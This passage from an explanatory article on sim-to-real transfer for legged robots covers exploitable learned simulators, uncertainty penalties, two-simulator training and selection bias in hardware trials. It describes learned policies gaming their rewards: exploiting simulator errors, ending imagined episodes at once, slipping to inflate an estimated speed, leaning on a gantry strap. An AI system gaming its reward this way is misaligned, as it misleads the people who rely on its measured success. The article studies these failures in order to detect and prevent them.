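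*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (November 2026) examined this problem in an entirely learned simulator. The independent researcher Joyjeet Singh rebuilt a published neural-network simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. He trained single-network versions on the 10,000 rows of data published with the original. The data cover 200 seconds of trotting, during which the robot never fell.

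The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes in these simulators, but in all 80 episodes outside them. Those 80 episodes ran in MuJoCo, using a model of the robot that Singh had built by hand. He used no physical robot, and even the original recordings came from a simulator. His physics model was at least good enough for a sound policy to walk in, since the original developers' policy fell there only once in 80 episodes.

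The failed policies also had higher simulated returns (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than a policy trained in the developers' released simulator (2.07). The developers' policy fell in 10% of its test episodes, whereas a team choosing by simulated return would have picked a policy that always fell. Training had led the failed policies into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' policy.

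Singh then tried something closer to an ordinary correction, fine-tuning the released simulator on data from his physics model and testing 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted that physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced failing policies. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to ruin the simulator. Singh doesn't know why, and all 18 copies descend from one simulator, so other corrections may be less likely to fail. Still, a closer match to the log is not enough reason to trust the next policy.

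One remedy is to record a wider range of motions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that the data must cover the states and actions the policy will explore, because a learned model otherwise makes plausible but wrong predictions about them. Its method also penalizes the policy for entering regions where the model is uncertain.

Such a penalty needs careful tuning. In the released ANYmal simulator, five parts of the network make separate predictions, and their disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Singh found that this measure ranked errors well but was too small by a factor of 6.6 one step ahead and 31 after 100 steps, so no single penalty weight can correct both. In another simulator, which he had trained on 6 million steps of data, the penalty meant to prevent simulator exploits outweighed any reward for walking. The policy learned to exploit the reward by ending each imagined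 episode at once, and the average length fell from 228 steps to one.

A team can also keep the new policy close to the old one. *QuadVerse* (2026) starts from a policy that already walks, so that further training stays near the motions on which its correction is reliable. This makes sense for improving a gait, but it gives little protection if the robot has to learn something new.

Before training anything in a corrected simulator, a team can test it by running a policy already known to work. In Singh's experiments, the performance of the developers' policy in each simulator had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. Ranking the simulators by prediction error eight steps ahead put them partly in reverse order. The test may have measured only how much each copy differed from the original, so it needs confirmation elsewhere. But it takes little effort,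 and a team that has run hardware trials already has policies whose real behaviour it knows.

### The Apollo argument against too much realism

Repeatedly correcting a simulator can also make it worse for training policies. *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper from the University of Texas at Austin and Apptronik, the maker of the Apollo humanoid, gives two reasons.

The first problem is organizational. Parameters fitted in one simulator may not work in another, because the two calculate contacts and joint motion differently. After months of fitting, a team can't easily switch, even if another simulator would suit its next project better. The paper calls this simulator lock-in.

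The other reason is that realistic motors can make early training very inefficient, especially for a large robot. A policy begins by trying random joint targets. The joint's stiffness turns each target into a torque, and a heavier robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up. Suppose an engineer enlarges every dimension of a robot by a factor c. Its mass grows with c³ and the length of its limbs with c, so the required stiffness grows with c⁴. The paper assumes that the motors' maximum torque grows only with their volume, or c³. This gives

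stiffness / maximum torque ∝ c.

If a random target 0.2 radians away uses 50% of the available torque on a small robot, the same target uses all the available torque on a robot twice the size. Larger random targets all produce the same maximum torque, so the policy learns little from trying them. Lower stiffness would make learning easier, but the resulting policy would not transfer to the real robot.

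The proposed solution uses two simulators. A policy first learns to walk in an idealized one, without joint friction, delays or limits on torque and speed. Meanwhile, another network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A second policy, the only one used on the robot, then trains in a simulator that the team has validated against hardware, where it is rewarded for matching the predicted poses.

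A policy could exploit many errors in the idealized simulator, but the method passes only the poses to the second policy. If a leap needs impossible torque, the second policy can't copy it in the validated simulator, which has realistic motors. The second policy can still exploit any error in the validated simulator, so the team has to keep correcting it. The proposal therefore reduces lock-in but doesn't end it, because the team can freely change only the idealized simulator.

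The argument about learning is plausible for large robots, but there is little evidence for it. The paper describes one walking policy for Apollo and gives no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained only in the accurate simulator. Fey and colleagues had good results from training directly with realistic motors, though on the much lighter G1, where the problem should be smaller.

### Learning on the robot

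A policy that learns on the robot can't exploit a simulator's physics, because real outcomes determine its reward. But getting enough data is difficult. According to *HumanoidNDM* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on hardware remains unstable when data are limited and the dynamics are as complex as a humanoid's. Most methods therefore use the simulator to reduce how much the robot has to learn on hardware.

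*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) does this by leaving most of the policy unchanged. The policy first trains in 1,000 randomized simulations, with a short list of numbers describing each one's physics as an extra input. The right numbers for the real humanoid are unknown, so the method freezes the network that chooses actions and searches for the numbers that make the robot walk best. The robot can adapt its gait but has much less freedom to develop a strange new one.

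In *TRANSIC* (2024), a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The software records the joint positions before and after the intervention, and a separate network learns to predict the correction. Training the original policy directly on these corrections caused large motions and could make the policy collapse.

The simulator can also help when a policy trained in it fails completely. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm had to push a puck to a goal. A policy trained in simulation to do this failed in all six real trials. The team then used the simulator to train several policies that moved the puck in varied ways, ran them on the real arm, and learned the task from the resulting data. This succeeded in all six trials. If the two methods were equally good, a split this complete would happen by chance only 0.2% of the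 time. Exploring requires less precision than solving the task, so a simulator may be accurate enough to train exploration policies even if it is too inaccurate to train a policy for the task itself.

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a policy should never stop learning if a reward signal is still available after deployment, because robots wear with use and no simulator can include everything they will meet. The argument depends on that reward being trustworthy. A robot's exact speed is available in simulation, but on hardware the software has to estimate it from sensors, which a policy may learn to fool.

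Suppose the software calculates walking speed from leg-joint motion, assuming that the foot on the ground stays still. If the body moves forward at 0.5 metres a second while the foot slides backwards at 0.3, the estimate is 0.8. A policy rewarded for this estimated speed could learn to slip. This would be a reward exploit, since the physics is real, and the policy would pass any hardware trial that used the same estimate. The camera-blocking gripper described by Dharna and colleagues worked the same way.

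A policy can also exploit safety equipment. A robot trained to walk while strapped to a gantry might learn to lean on the strap to stay upright with less effort. A team should therefore test the policy with the strap slack and judge it by a measurement that was not part of its reward, such as the time the robot takes to cross a marked distance.

Trial results also go out of date quickly if the policy keeps learning. Twenty successful runs on Monday are evidence about the policy as it was that day, but it may walk differently by Friday. One way to avoid this is to run a fixed version on the robot in service while a copy keeps learning, and to replace the fixed version only after the copy has passed its own trials.

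### When the trials become part of training

Whichever response a team chooses, it will test the new policy on the robot, find another problem, and try again. After enough rounds, the trials are no longer an independent test, because the team has used their results to choose the policy.

Suppose a team has ten policies, each with a 70% success rate, and gives each one 20 trials. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 85%, but the policy that earned it would average 70% in new trials. This is the same effect as simulation optimization bias, except that the scores come from hardware trials. If some policies really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real, but its score will usually still be too high.

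Even with a pass mark, a weak policy can pass by chance if the team tests enough policies. If the team requires 18 successes in 20 runs, a policy with a true success rate of 70% has only a 3.5% chance of passing. With ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 30%. The same happens if the team tests up to ten successive versions of one policy, none better than the last, and stops at the first pass.

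Repeating only the failed runs is also misleading because some would succeed on a second try without any fix. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time from any starting position will fail about six of 20 runs. If the team makes a useless change and repeats those six, about four will succeed. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports this problem with software meant to rescue a robot policy in trouble. In one setting, the policy would have recovered without help in about two thirds of the apparent rescues. The paper recommends running a few hundred paired episodes that compare the real correction with a placebo in the same scene.

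Even when an improvement is genuine, its cause may be unclear. *XPACE* (2026) tested each version of a policy in 20 real trials per task from the same starting conditions, and the version with extra training did better on all three tasks. The paper acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of the new training data from the effect of longer training. A team testing a simulator correction can avoid this problem by training a third policy in the uncorrected simulator for the same length of time.

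The team can avoid selection bias by keeping some trials out of development. Before comparing policies, it sets aside conditions for testing only the final candidate, and decides how many runs to make and what counts as a success. The confidence bounds discussed earlier determine the number of runs. The team then reports only the result of these final runs, excluding the scores that helped to choose the candidate.

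Repeating the trials under the old conditions removes the luck from the winning policy's score, but it can't show whether months of adjustments have fitted the policy to one laboratory floor. To test for that, the held-out trials need floors, objects, starting positions or robots that nobody used during development. A laboratory with only one robot can still reserve another room and a box of unfamiliar objects. If the policy fails there and the team changes it in response, the next version needs a new room and new objects, because the old ones have become part of development.
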